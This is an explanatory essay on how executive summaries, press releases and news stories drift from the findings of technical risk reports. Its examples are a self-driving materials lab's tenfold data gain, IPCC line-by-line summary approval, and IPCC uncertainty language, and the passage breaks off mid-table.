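# How summaries and news coverage depart from the findings of technical risk reports

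## What should a summary preserve, and how can its meaning change?

In a technical risk report, experts gather the evidence about a danger, such as a warming climate or a new AI model, and judge how serious it is. They also explain their methods and state their caveats, which are limits on a finding, such as the conditions of a test, the size of a sample, an assumption or a degree of doubt. All this makes the reports long, and most people who hear of one never open it. They read a summary, a press release, a news story or only a headline. Each has its own writer, purpose and word limit, and the meaning of a finding can change from one to the next.

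### The chain of texts

The chain usually begins with a study, in which a few researchers describe one piece of work to other specialists. The next step is the full technical report, with its methods, evidence and stated limits. Its writers may have run the tests themselves, as an AI company does with its own models, or a large panel may have weighed hundreds of studies on behalf of governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) is the second kind of report, and involved more than 100 experts. So is the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), which contains the first findings of a 40-member panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 and was written for the UN's member states.

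An executive summary is a short account of a report, written by the report's authors or their staff and published with it. It is for ministers, officials and managers who have fifteen minutes to read it. The UN panel's summary takes up three pages at the front of a document of nearly sixty pages.

An institution's communications office sends press releases to editors and reporters, hoping for coverage. The United Nations (2026) press release for the panel's launch on 1 July 2026 consists largely of statements by the panel's two chairs, the Secretary-General and a UN envoy, along with a list of topics and an offer of interviews. Reporters then write stories for the public, often within hours. Frequently, an editor rather than the reporter writes the headline, for people who may read nothing further.

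Massoud (2026) covered the launch for The National the same day. The sentences Massoud attributed to "the report" come from its executive summary, so a reader of the story gets a reporter's selection from the panel's own selection of its findings, and has no way to tell that the findings were selected twice.

The links don't always come in this order. A university may issue a press release about a single study, and newspapers may cover it without any panel in between. In that case, the study replaces the full report as the text to check against.

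### Omission and drift

A summary is faithful if its readers don't form beliefs that reading the full report would correct. Every summary leaves out most of the report, and it can do so and still pass this test. An account that fails the test shows drift, which is a difference in meaning between the full report's finding and the later account of it. Drift can make the finding stronger than the full report supports (overstatement), make it weaker (understatement), or turn it into a finding about something else.

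Massoud's story makes a harmless cut. It quotes the panel on the "enormous" potential benefits of AI, and then on the challenges that rapid development presents to policymakers. Between those two statements, the original has a sentence about what AI can do for sustainable development, health science and education if people deploy it "thoughtfully". Massoud dropped the whole sentence, including the condition, so readers miss some information but aren't misled. Keeping the claim about what AI can do but cutting "thoughtfully" would have changed the meaning.

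Rewording in plain language is harmless too. "An order of magnitude" and "ten times" mean the same thing, and a summary for ministers should probably use "ten times".

The test's result depends on who is reading, so a summary has to be judged by its intended readers. A specialist will fill in a missing condition that a minister has no reason to suspect. The test also checks a summary against the full report, not against the facts, so a faithful summary of a mistaken report repeats the mistake. A summariser who corrects the mistake without saying so has departed from the report, even though readers may be better off.

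Most drift falls into a handful of kinds. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a full report contained this finding: in a trial at two hospitals, nurses who used a note-writing program, with a supervisor checking its output, probably spent about 30% less time on paperwork, and made slightly more errors in patients' records. A later text could go wrong in these ways:

- Another quantity replaces the measured one: "The program makes nurses 30% more productive."
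- A condition drops out: "Nurses in the trial probably saved 30% of their paperwork time", with no word about the supervisor.
- Certainty rises or falls: "The trial proved that the program saves time", or "The program might conceivably save time."
- The result spreads beyond its sample: "The program probably cuts paperwork by 30% in hospitals everywhere."
- One finding pushes out the others: the time saved is in the summary and the errors are not.
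- A finding becomes advice: "Hospitals should adopt the program."

One sentence can combine several of these changes. Selection is perhaps the hardest to catch, because every remaining statement is true. Advice in a summary counts as drift only if the original report gave none. This matters most for bodies such as the UN panel, which are mandated not to prescribe policy.

Nearly all of these changes can understate a finding as well as exaggerate it. A summariser who kept the errors and left out the time saved would undersell the program. If engineers find that a dam would fail in a flood of the size that comes about once in fifty years, and a summariser writes that it would fail "in an extreme flood", readers will worry less than the engineers do. Overstatement and understatement refer to the finding, not the danger. Overstating a finding that a company's safeguards work fairly well, for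 example, makes the danger look smaller.

### The self-driving laboratory

A real case shows that a few words can change a summary's meaning. *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari, Dickerson and colleagues, 2025) described a faster way to collect data in a self-driving laboratory, a robotic platform where machine-learning software uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. The laboratory, at North Carolina State University, made cadmium selenide (CdSe) quantum dots, crystals so small that their size determines the colour they glow.

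The ingredients flow through a heated tube, and the longer they stay in it, the larger the crystals tend to grow. Such a laboratory normally keeps the flow fixed, waits for the output to settle, takes a measurement and starts again. The team instead changed the flow continuously while measuring, and calculated which fixed-flow experiment each reading corresponded to. In 21 paired checks, the calculated and directly measured colours typically differed by about 4 nanometres of wavelength, less than 5% of the range explored.

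The university's press office announced the result in NC State's *Researchers Hit 'Fast Forward' on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs*, with the paper's abstract at the foot. The news site ScienceDaily ran a story on it, which reappeared with its headline as the Lifeboat Foundation's *This AI-powered lab runs itself—and discovers new materials 10x faster* (2025). A year later the UN panel cited the paper twice in the body of its report, and a similar claim turned up in its executive summary. The gain reads as follows in each:

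| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Abstract, Delgado-Licona and colleagues | "at least an order-of-magnitude improvement in data acquisition efficiency" |
| Press release, NC State | "at least 10 times more data than previous techniques" |
| ScienceDaily headline, via Lifeboat Foundation | "discovers new materials 10x faster" |
| Body of the panel's report, United Nations | "more than tenfold higher data throughput in materials discovery" |
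| Executive summary, United Nations | "more than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery" |

All five texts report a tenfold increase, but they differ on what increased. The abstract, the press release and the body of the UN report refer to growth in data, whereas the headline and the executive summary refer to growth in discovery.

The press office also told editors that the advance "dramatically expedites materials discovery research", but it gave a number for the data and none for discovery. The idea of faster discovery came from the paper. Its title and the last sentence of its abstract both refer to accelerating discovery, though neither gives a figure.

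The executive summary changed other wording too. The panel credited the gain to "agentic AI systems", meaning AI that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. The label has some basis, since the laboratory's software does choose experiments during a search. But the tenfold figure comes from 15 runs whose settings a standard sampling scheme had fixed in advance, and the abstract's comparison is with other self-driving laboratories. Both sides of that comparison used AI, and they differed in how they ran the chemistry.

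The claim refers to "labs" and "materials", but the figure is based on one laboratory and one material. The team also tried continuous flow on indium phosphide, but checked it against only two ordinary experiments. In the body of the UN report, the next sentence adds that such gains depend on task design, benchmarking and human oversight. The summary does not include this condition alongside the claim.

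Some of these changes were already in the body of the report, which refers to "self-driving labs" in general and omits both CdSe and what the new method was faster than. A reader could easily think the comparison was with human chemists.

#### Why ten times the data need not mean ten times the discoveries

The tenfold figure is a piece of arithmetic about time. One continuous run lasted 24 minutes and, in most cases, covered stays in the tube from 1 to 8.5 minutes. Delgado-Licona and colleagues took one reading for each half-minute step, 16 in all, and worked out how long the stop-and-wait method would have needed to produce the same 16. They assumed that the output settles after four times the length of the stay. That gives

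4 × (1 + 1.5 + 2 + … + 8.5) = 304 minutes.

Over the 15 runs, some of which contributed fewer readings, the totals came to 4,414 minutes against 360, a factor of 12.3.

The factor depends on the interval between readings. With readings a minute apart, the same calculation gives a factor of 6 for a full run. *Intelligent Flow Chemistry* (Alsaiari, 2025), a master's thesis on the same work, assumes a reading every ten seconds and gets 720 data points where 15 ordinary experiments would give 15, a factor of 48. An earlier conference abstract, *A Data-Rich Self-Driving Fluidic Lab for Accelerated Development of Colloidal Quantum Dots* (Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues, 2025), reports that data throughput rose "over 100-fold". These figures can all come from fair counts of readings, but they can't all be the factor by which the laboratory sped up discovery.

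An extra reading from a continuous run is also generally less informative than a new experiment. The recipe has six settings, and a continuous run varies only the length of the stay, while the temperatures and ingredient proportions remain fixed. Its readings therefore lie along a single line through a large space of possible recipes, whereas separate experiments can be scattered across that space.

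Then there is the search itself, the part of the work that most resembles discovery. The team trained a model on the data from the 15 runs and used it to look for recipes for four target colours, with ten experiments for each. All of those were of the ordinary stop-and-wait kind. Alsaiari lists continuous runs in the search as future work. The first attempt came within about 4 nanometres of the target for every colour, which suggests that the model had learned a good deal. Purity of colour took longer: by Alsaiari's account the best result came by the fifth attempt for three of the colours, and the remaining one needed all ten. (The press office had the laboratory identifying "the best material candidates on the very first try", which fits the colour but not the quality.)

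More generally, suppose that collecting data takes up a share *p* of the time in a discovery project, and that this part becomes ten times faster while the rest stays as it was. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/10).

If data collection is half the work of a project, collecting data ten times as fast makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast. If it is 90% of the work, the project goes 5.3 times as fast. Better data might also shorten the rest of the work by steering researchers away from dead ends, and the overall gain could then be larger, possibly more than tenfold. The increase in data alone therefore doesn't show how much faster the project goes.

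It is also unclear what the speed of discovery would be in a case like this. Stein and Gregoire (2019), in *Progress and prospects for accelerating materials science with automated and autonomous workflows*, attribute the most important materials discoveries to lucky finds in neighbouring research and to decades of systematic development. The North Carolina team was finding recipes for a known material; Alsaiari's reference list includes a 1993 paper on making it. Alsaiari does write that the whole cycle, from first sampling to continuous production, can fit into a single day, but that is a different claim about speed from a tenfold increase.

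#### Where the wording came from

The sentence in the executive summary is drift when judged by what a reader would believe. A minister who read only the summary would conclude that AI agents now find new materials more than ten times as fast as before. Page 23 of the same document would correct that belief, but the summary has no reference to it beside the claim.

There is no public account of how the sentence came about. The ScienceDaily headline had made the same substitution a year earlier, but that does not show that anyone on the panel saw it. The panel's writers could just as easily have made the change while condensing their own text, or have had the paper's title in mind.

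Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the inaccurate wording, since the phrase in the executive summary is two words longer than the accurate one in the body. Headlines can also keep the right noun. The trade site Labcompare titled its coverage *Study: Dynamic Flow Experiments Increase Materials Data 10-fold in Automated Labs*, which is as long as ScienceDaily's headline.

The next sentence of the panel's summary weakens a claim instead, a change that an editor checking only for exaggeration would miss. In the body, AI assistance "can cut" the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings, but in the summary it "may have reduced" that work.

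## What do governments change in a negotiated scientific summary?

Outsiders can't trace how the UN's AI panel arrived at the wording of its executive summary, but climate summaries are much better documented. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the governments of 195 member countries go through each summary sentence by sentence with its authors. Reporters from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a specialist news service, sit in the room and record who asks for what, and researchers have compared the drafts.

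Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess the published research on climate change. It does no research of its own. In a cycle of five to seven years, three working groups of scientists review the literature, one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on mitigation (reducing emissions). Each group writes a report, and a synthesis report then combines their results. Each of the four reports has a summary for policymakers (SPM) of perhaps 20 to 30 pages. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) calls the SPM the most widely read part of the IPCC's work. Hughes learned in interviews that authors expect hardly anyone but reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter.

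### From the authors' draft to the approved text

Governments have a say before anyone writes a word, because they approve the outline of each report. Some have used that stage to oppose terms such as "fossil fuel", according to De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, who observed IPCC meetings from 2014 to 2022. The scientists then write their chapters, and the summary goes through these steps:

1. A team of authors, usually two from each chapter, drafts the summary under the scientists who chair the working group.
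2. Governments send in written comments.
3. The authors revise the draft.
4. Governments and authors meet in a plenary session, usually for a week, and agree the summary line by line.
5. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without discussing individual sentences.

While revising, the authors check that they can use the chapters to defend every statement, and look for sentences that some government will reject. De Pryck writes that this may lead to self-censorship, though authors sometimes leave such a sentence in and prepare to defend it.

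In the plenary, any delegate may question a sentence. The authors then explain it, refuse to change it or suggest another wording. If the argument drags on, the chair may send the people who disagree to a "huddle" at the back of the room. Bigger disputes go to a "contact group", a side meeting with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence passes once nobody else asks to speak.

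Delegates can spend a long time on very little text. Hughes describes an early session at which a working group's co-chair presented a 40-page draft and delegates contested every line, and in places every word. In 1995, delegates from major oil-exporting countries objected to calling human influence on the climate "appreciable". *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* retells the climate scientist Michael Mann's account, in which the debate lasted two days and ended with "discernible". The change removed a claim about size, since an appreciable influence is fairly large, while a discernible one only has to be detectable.

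In the final step, after governments have accepted the chapters, the authors may correct grammar and make minor edits. According to the IPCC's fact sheet on the procedure, the only other changes they may make are to keep the chapters consistent with the approved summary, and they must identify those changes in writing. A summary normally has to match its report, but here the report may also be changed to match the summary, so someone who compares the two published texts could miss a difference that existed when the meeting began.

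In March 2023, delegates met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the most recent synthesis report, and argued about whether changes to the summary should carry over to the longer report. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) reports that Saudi Arabia asked the authors to delete a sentence from the longer report because delegates had already deleted it from the summary. France replied that this depended on why the sentence had been deleted. Switzerland said that the summary had to be based on the longer report, but that the reverse wasn't required. An author explained that the sentence had been dropped from the summary only to save space.

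### Who can block what

Approval needs consensus, so one determined government can keep a new sentence out of the summary. The report's authors can also keep one out. Hughes describes them as the judges of whether new wording fits the underlying report, and De Pryck writes that overriding them would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. The authors also decide each finding's confidence level. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" label in 2023, the chair reminded delegates that such labels were the authors' responsibility.

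Neither governments nor authors can force a sentence into the summary, so the authors can block false statements but can't guarantee that true ones stay. Their strongest threat is to resign. John Broome, a philosopher who helped write the 2014 synthesis report, recalls that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

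The rules allow a disputed sentence to stay if the disagreement is recorded, for example in a footnote. But De Pryck found that delegates don't like to see their country named in a footnote to a famous document, and usually ask to have their reservations put in the minutes instead. Everyone can also agree to delete the sentence, which embarrasses no government but leaves readers with no sign that it existed.

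Governments find it harder to remove something from the authors' draft than to block an addition. At the 2023 meeting, for example, India asked to delete a sentence saying that the concentration of carbon dioxide in 2019 was higher than at any time in at least 2 million years. Nineteen countries objected, and the sentence stayed unchanged. France proposed adding a figure that traced the path from emissions to warming. Fifteen countries supported the proposal, but Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it, and the figure was not added.

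### What changed in eight summaries

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) is the best source on typical changes, which anecdotes like these can't show. It compares the draft that went to governments for comment with the final text for each of the eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. All eight grew, by between 17% and 53%. The average length rose from 5,572 words to 7,270 for the 2007 summaries, and from 8,309 to 10,518 for those from 2013–14.

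A summary can grow and still lose much of its content, so Mach and colleagues also divided the number of words deleted by the number added. In six of the summaries the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17, or at most 17 words deleted for every 100 added. It was 0.33 for the 2014 summary on mitigation and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts. Attendees had described the meetings on these two summaries as unusually tense. Mach and colleagues leave open whether the tension led to cuts or whether heavy rewriting by the authors beforehand put the delegates in a bad mood.

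They followed one summary, the 2014 one on impacts, through the whole process. They counted 886 separate revisions, splitting changes to a single sentence where the reasons for them differed. The authors made 598 of these before the plenary, in response to the written comments, and the other 288 came during it. Each revision then received up to two purposes from a list of eleven. The shares were:

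| Purpose of revision | Before the plenary | In the plenary | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% | 16% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% | 13% |
| Comprehensiveness, such as more examples | 8% | 15% | 11% |
| Emphasis | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% | 9% |
| Typographical adjustment | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% | 5% |
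| Balance | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Background context | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Rules and conventions of approval | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| No second purpose | 9% | 5% | 8% |

Most of this looks like ordinary editing. The plenary concentrated more on what governments wanted to know, and it accounted for about a third of the revisions but 46% of the growth in length. Much of the extra text consisted of explanations and of examples that interested governments, many of which went into three long tables.

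The row on qualification is the most relevant to caveats. Of the 886 revisions, 89, or one in ten, changed how far the text qualified a statement. In the plenary, 34 of 288 did. The table gives five per cent because its percentages are shares of purposes, and each revision could be assigned two purposes. The counts combine changes that added a qualification with changes that removed one, so they don't show whether the summary ended up more or less cautious than the draft.

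Another reason to be cautious about these figures is that three of the four people who did the study, Mach, Mastrandrea and Field, had helped edit the volume whose summary they were coding. Field had also co-chaired the working group. Mach assigned the purposes, and Freeman, who was not among the volume's editors, checked them. Having been in the room probably helped them know why a phrase had changed. But people who had changed a sentence to make it clearer were also likely to classify the change as a clarification, where an outsider might have seen a softer claim.

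Word counts do not measure fidelity, because twenty extra words may restore a condition or blur a finding. The summary the researchers traced also came from a fairly harmonious meeting, with a deletion ratio of only 0.12. They did not trace the mitigation summary that governments approved two weeks later, over which the worst disputes took place.

The split between 598 and 288 also doesn't show how many changes came from scientists and how many from governments. The authors made the early revisions in response to governments' comments, and neither number includes anything they left out of the first draft to avoid a dispute.

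### The cuts of 2014

The meeting on mitigation took place in Berlin in April 2014, while countries were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Governments removed three figures and ten panels of figures from the summary, all showing greenhouse gas emissions for countries grouped by region or income. They also cut the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233. When they approved the synthesis report that autumn, they removed a 156-word box that gathered the findings relevant to Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which states the convention's aim of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate.

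De Pryck argues that governments disputed these subjects because they bore directly on the talks. A graph of emissions by income group raises the question of which countries should cut more, and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, also disputed in Berlin, amounts to a verdict on an existing treaty. Several governments did not want an IPCC document that their opponents could quote at the next round. Some of the scientists left complaining that the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers.

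Hughes gives more weight to another view of the dispute over country groups. The emissions data are measurements, but sorting countries by income is a choice about how to present them, and a different grouping would give a different impression. Most of the people who make that choice also come from a small group of countries. In the last two assessment cycles, 60% of the authors who drafted summaries came from 14 countries, and a third came from the United States, Germany and the UK. For governments of developing countries, the approval session is the main chance to challenge how rich countries' scientists have framed the problem. This is a fair argument for replacing the figure or adding a second one beside it, but a weaker argument for omitting it.

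Most of the politically sensitive passages that Mach and colleagues examined grew longer, some of them by a lot. The findings on the apparent slowdown in warming after 1998, which the news had covered heavily before the 2013 meeting, went from 54 words to 128. A box on Article 2 in the impacts summary survived the March 2014 meeting and grew from 445 words to 593, seven months before the similar box in the synthesis summary was removed. Mach and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how the chairs run the meeting. Field and a fellow co-chair ran the one in March.

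Deleting a finding is less serious than stating a false one, because nothing in a false statement prompts a reader to check it. The test in the first section was whether a summary's readers form beliefs that the full report would correct. Someone who read the mitigation summary after the Berlin negotiations would have had no figure for any group of countries, rather than a wrong one. The chapters, which governments accept without line-by-line negotiation, were still available to anyone who knew to look there.

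Deletions can mislead if they all concern the same kind of subject. A reader who finds only two hundred words on international cooperation may reasonably suppose that researchers have little to say about it. The findings omitted in 2014 touched on the duties of particular groups of countries, and the summary included no note that they were left out because of diplomacy rather than weak evidence.

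### Politicised or improved?

Critics say that governments use the approval process to protect their interests. De Pryck reports several forms of this criticism: that delegates insert vague words and excessive qualifications, that the need for consensus favours wording that nobody objects to, and that in the IPCC's early years Saudi Arabia and the United States tried to keep attention on the remaining uncertainties to delay action.

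Defenders reply that most comments make the text clearer, that the authors' veto protects the science, and that governments which have approved a summary can't easily dispute it later. John Houghton, who co-chaired the physical-science working group in the early assessments, wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed the wording for political or ideological reasons. The cuts of 2014 make his claim hard to maintain as a general rule, but the defenders' other arguments don't depend on it.

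The 2023 meeting is a good place to test both views, since the Bulletin's record covers the arguments in the main hall point by point. (It does not cover what people said in huddles and contact groups.)

#### Changes that brought the text closer to the science

In several cases delegates themselves noticed where the draft departed from its sources. France pointed out that the draft referred to avoiding maladaptation, meaning adaptation that backfires, while the earlier approved text had said only that it could be reduced. The authors restored the weaker word. India noted that a statement on mental health held only for the regions that scientists had assessed, and got a footnote saying so. India also objected that one panel of a figure on future impacts came from a single study whose data were mostly from temperate regions, and an author offered to add a footnote about this too. After the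 EU complained that a wide range for future warming hid the best estimate, the approved version gave a best estimate of 3.2°C with a range of 2.2 to 3.5°C.

Summaries tend to omit caveats like these. A footnote about sample coverage is correct even if the delegates who asked for it had their own interests in mind, and governments have a reason to look for such gaps that a friendly editor lacks.

Some additions are harder to classify. At Saudi Arabia's request, the authors specified that emissions from existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would exceed the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C "without additional abatement". The condition is accurate, since capturing the emissions would reduce the total, but it also serves Saudi Arabia's interest in continuing to sell oil.

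#### The sentence on solar and wind

The best-known dispute concerned the cost of renewable energy. On the Saturday evening, Denmark, supported by Norway and Germany, asked to add that electricity from solar panels and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The authors instead suggested saying that keeping emission-intensive systems going "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to cleaner ones. India and Brazil thought that this wording favoured developed countries. Finland and Denmark wanted the point about cheap solar and wind made plainly, but the meeting approved the suggested sentence.

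The approved wording is much weaker than Denmark's, with "may" in place of "is now" and "some regions and sectors" in place of "many regions". It also makes a different comparison, because Denmark was comparing sources of energy, while the authors were comparing the costs of keeping and replacing whole systems. A minister who read only this sentence would not learn that new sources of electricity were already cheaper than fossil fuels across much of the world.

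In the Bulletin's account, Denmark requested the sentence on photovoltaics and wind from the floor, and the authors supplied the substitute on emission-intensive systems. The account gives no indication that Denmark's sentence had been in the authors' draft. Later coverage made the change sound more dramatic. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* quoted two Axios reporters, who had read the Bulletin's account and wrote that the first sentence "became" the second. A reader would think that scientists had written a blunt sentence and diplomats had rewritten it.

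Saudi Arabia used its veto to keep out a statement that other governments wanted, and the authors then looked for wording that they could defend and everyone could tolerate. Saudi Arabia could not use the procedure to insert the opposite claim, that renewables cost more. The critics are therefore right that an interested government weakened the message, but the authors kept control of what the summary asserted, as the defenders say.

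Inside Climate News also relayed a stronger accusation, that delegates had in many cases secured changes that directly contradict the scientific evidence. None of its examples shows this. They are removals, attempted removals and softer phrasings. Two of them concern a sentence saying that plant-based diets can cut emissions by up to half compared with an average Western diet, and a reference to "vested interests" as an obstacle. Both come from comparing a draft leaked in 2021 with the March 2023 text. The comparison can show that a sentence was removed, but by itself it can't show who removed it or at which stage of the two years of drafting and review in between.

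Sometimes no one could remember why the wording had changed. When China asked why a passage on finance now referred to developing "regions" instead of developing "countries", an author answered that the authors were "as depleted as delegates" and no longer knew, and they changed it back to "countries".

#### How much the shared ownership is worth

By that point the meeting had been running around the clock for two days. It ended 49 hours late, and many delegates from developing countries had left by Saturday night because they could not change their travel plans. On Sunday Brazil's delegate told the room that once he left, nobody from South America would remain, and there was already nobody from Africa. Those who stayed agreed informally to change the text only where necessary. Countries whose delegates had left could no longer use their veto, which weakens the claim that all governments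 share in the result.

Approving a summary has not always committed governments to its findings. In 2018 the United States joined the consensus on the summary of a special report on warming of 1.5°C, then had the minutes state that it did not endorse all the findings. At the UN climate conference a few weeks later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. But campaigners have begun to cite approved summaries as evidence in court, De Pryck notes, because governments have approved every line.

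Approval has mixed effects on clarity. Four of the eight summaries that Mach and colleagues examined became easier to read during approval, by the simplest measure of readability, which is based on word and sentence length. Most of the eight also came to link their ideas more explicitly. But the summaries remained full of jargon, and had more of it than comparable summaries from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment, whose authors had worked with professional editors.

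The defenders seem to be right about most of the text, and the critics about a narrow but important part of it. During approval, governments can remove or weaken findings that bear on which countries should act, or on the future of a product that some countries export.

### When governments can't agree at all

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has used a similar procedure for its Global Environment Outlook, an assessment that appears roughly every five years. The seventh edition involved 287 experts from 82 countries. UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future* lists two government reviews of the draft summary, in the winter of 2024–25 and from August to October 2025. Governments then met in Nairobi at the end of October to approve it line by line. After five days they had not agreed on a text, which had never happened before in the series.

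eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*, an AFP story, drew on the minutes of the meeting. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, and other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, defended their right to disagree and said that the United States had been fairly quiet until the very end. Robert Watson, a co-chair of the assessment, was blunter. In remarks that appear in e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, Watson said that the Americans had stayed away, then joined by teleconference to announce that they could not agree with most of the report.

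The report came out without a summary approved by governments, but its science was left intact. UNEP published the full text, some 1,240 pages, on 9 December 2025, and Andersen said that its integrity was beyond question. SDG Knowledge Hub lists an executive summary and a set of key messages alongside it, though a reader of the AFP story might suppose that there was no summary at all.

The summary's absence had consequences within days. UNEP's governing assembly was meeting in Nairobi when the report came out. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), delegates could not agree on how to refer to the report in the decision on UNEP's strategy for the next four years, so they omitted any mention of it. Ministers did welcome its launch in their closing declaration. The EU, supported by Mexico, had already put on record its regret that the summary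 had failed.

The executive summary avoided the compromises that the Nairobi meeting would have required, but authors can also drop conditions when governments don't negotiate the text. On the title page of *Global Environment Outlook 7 Executive Summary*, Abiye, Aguiar and colleagues promise that investing in the Earth now can bring "a trillion-dollar benefit for all". UNEP's website includes dates with the same claim, with annual benefits beginning around 2050 and reaching about $20 trillion by 2070. A finance ministry's delegate reviewing the title line by line would probably have asked when the benefits would begin.

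## Does uncertainty survive the move from chapter to summary to reader?

Many sentences in an IPCC summary include italicized terms, such as "high confidence" or "very likely", that show how sure the authors are. In this calibrated language, each term has a set definition that is the same in the chapters and the summary. Governments negotiate the sentences line by line but leave the confidence levels to the authors, so these caveats should be more likely than most to reach the reader unchanged. The uncertainty can still be distorted when the authors choose which findings to take from the chapters and when readers interpret the terms.

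### Confidence and likelihood

The rules come from the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which the IPCC kept for its sixth assessment. The note defines two scales.

Confidence is a judgement of how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence should rise with better evidence and closer agreement, but there is no formula, and two teams can reach different levels from the same ratings. The note says confidence should not be treated as a probability.

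Likelihood is a probability. Authors use it when statistics, models or the views of experts allow them to put a number on an outcome:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
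| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

\* Additional terms, for use where appropriate.

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". "About as likely as not" means that the authors estimate the probability to be near one half, not that they have no idea.

*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) quotes a statement from the fifth assessment that uses both the likelihood and confidence scales. It says that climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, is "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence), "extremely unlikely" below 1°C (high confidence) and "very unlikely" above 6°C (medium confidence). The worst case was therefore given a chance of at most 10%, but the evidence for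 that figure was considered weaker than the evidence for the other two. Someone planning for the worst case would want to know both things. When a likelihood term appears without a confidence level, it generally implies high or very high confidence.

### What the summaries leave behind

The researchers who traced the revisions to the 2014 impacts summary also counted uncertainty terms across the fourth and fifth assessments, and reported in 2017 that statements of low certainty were becoming rarer in the summaries. Janzwood (2020) extended the count to three special reports, on warming of 1.5°C, on land, and on the ocean and ice. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book of critical essays on the IPCC, discusses both counts. Janzwood's is more useful here because it includes the bodies of the chapters, while the earlier count went no further than the chapters' executive summaries.

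Summaries still use uncertainty terms, and more often than they used to. Those in the fourth assessment averaged 4.3 terms per page, while those of the land and ocean reports had 11.0 and 10.8. But the mix of terms changes between chapter and summary. Separate ratings of evidence and agreement are common in the chapters, but the summary on 1.5°C has none, and they make up only 1.5% of the terms in the land summary and 0.5% in the ocean summary. Confidence levels make up 79.4% of the terms in the 1.5°C summary, 93.6% in the land summary and 98.5% in the ocean summary.

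This conversion loses some information. Most of the authors Janzwood interviewed treated it as mechanical, so "limited evidence, high agreement" and "medium evidence, medium agreement" both appear in the summary as "medium confidence". But the first can describe a handful of studies that all point the same way, and the second a larger number that partly conflict. A minister might pay for more research in the first case and ask why the experts disagree in the second.

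Statements of low certainty are also fairly common in the chapter bodies but nearly absent from the summary. Janzwood's 14 interviews with authors and officials who train them help explain why. One author described a "reality check" in which the team asks why a low-confidence finding should take up scarce space. Another expected governments to reply to such findings, "Tell us the things you know". Authors are allowed to include these statements, but under the guidance note they should reserve them for areas of major concern and explain why they are there.

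This approach is reasonable for a thirty-page document, but it leaves out some important information. *Uncertainty* gives the example of the polar ice sheets. The fourth assessment left rapid ice flow out of its estimates of sea-level rise because its authors could not agree on it, and mentioned the omission only briefly. A town planning for the middle of the projected range needs a very different sea wall from one planning for the top. The 2010 guidance therefore encourages authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences.

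The authors also told Janzwood that they often merge findings, so two claims in a chapter, each with its own label, become one broader claim in the summary with a single label. One author's team took care to keep merged claims traceable to the evidence, but a reader of the summary cannot tell that such a claim combines two judgements.

Delegates at the approval meetings sometimes ask for weaker or stronger statements of certainty. *Uncertainty* recounts that in 2021 Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence on human influence, while Germany asked why it was only "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean. The authors defended both choices, saying that the statement on human influence was a fact and that natural variation could temporarily mask the difference in warming between land and ocean.

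### From 32.8% to 70.2%

Over a longer period, the summaries have come to sound much surer. Molina and Abadal (2021), in *The Evolution of Communicating the Uncertainty of Climate Change to Policymakers*, rated 837 statements from the summaries of four assessments on a five-point scale of certainty. The last column below gives their headline result, and the others group their counts:

| Assessment | Statements | High or very high certainty | Medium | Low or very low | Share high or very high |
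|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 383 | 126 | 179 | 78 | 32.8% |
| Third (2001) | 172 | 74 | 81 | 17 | 43.0% |
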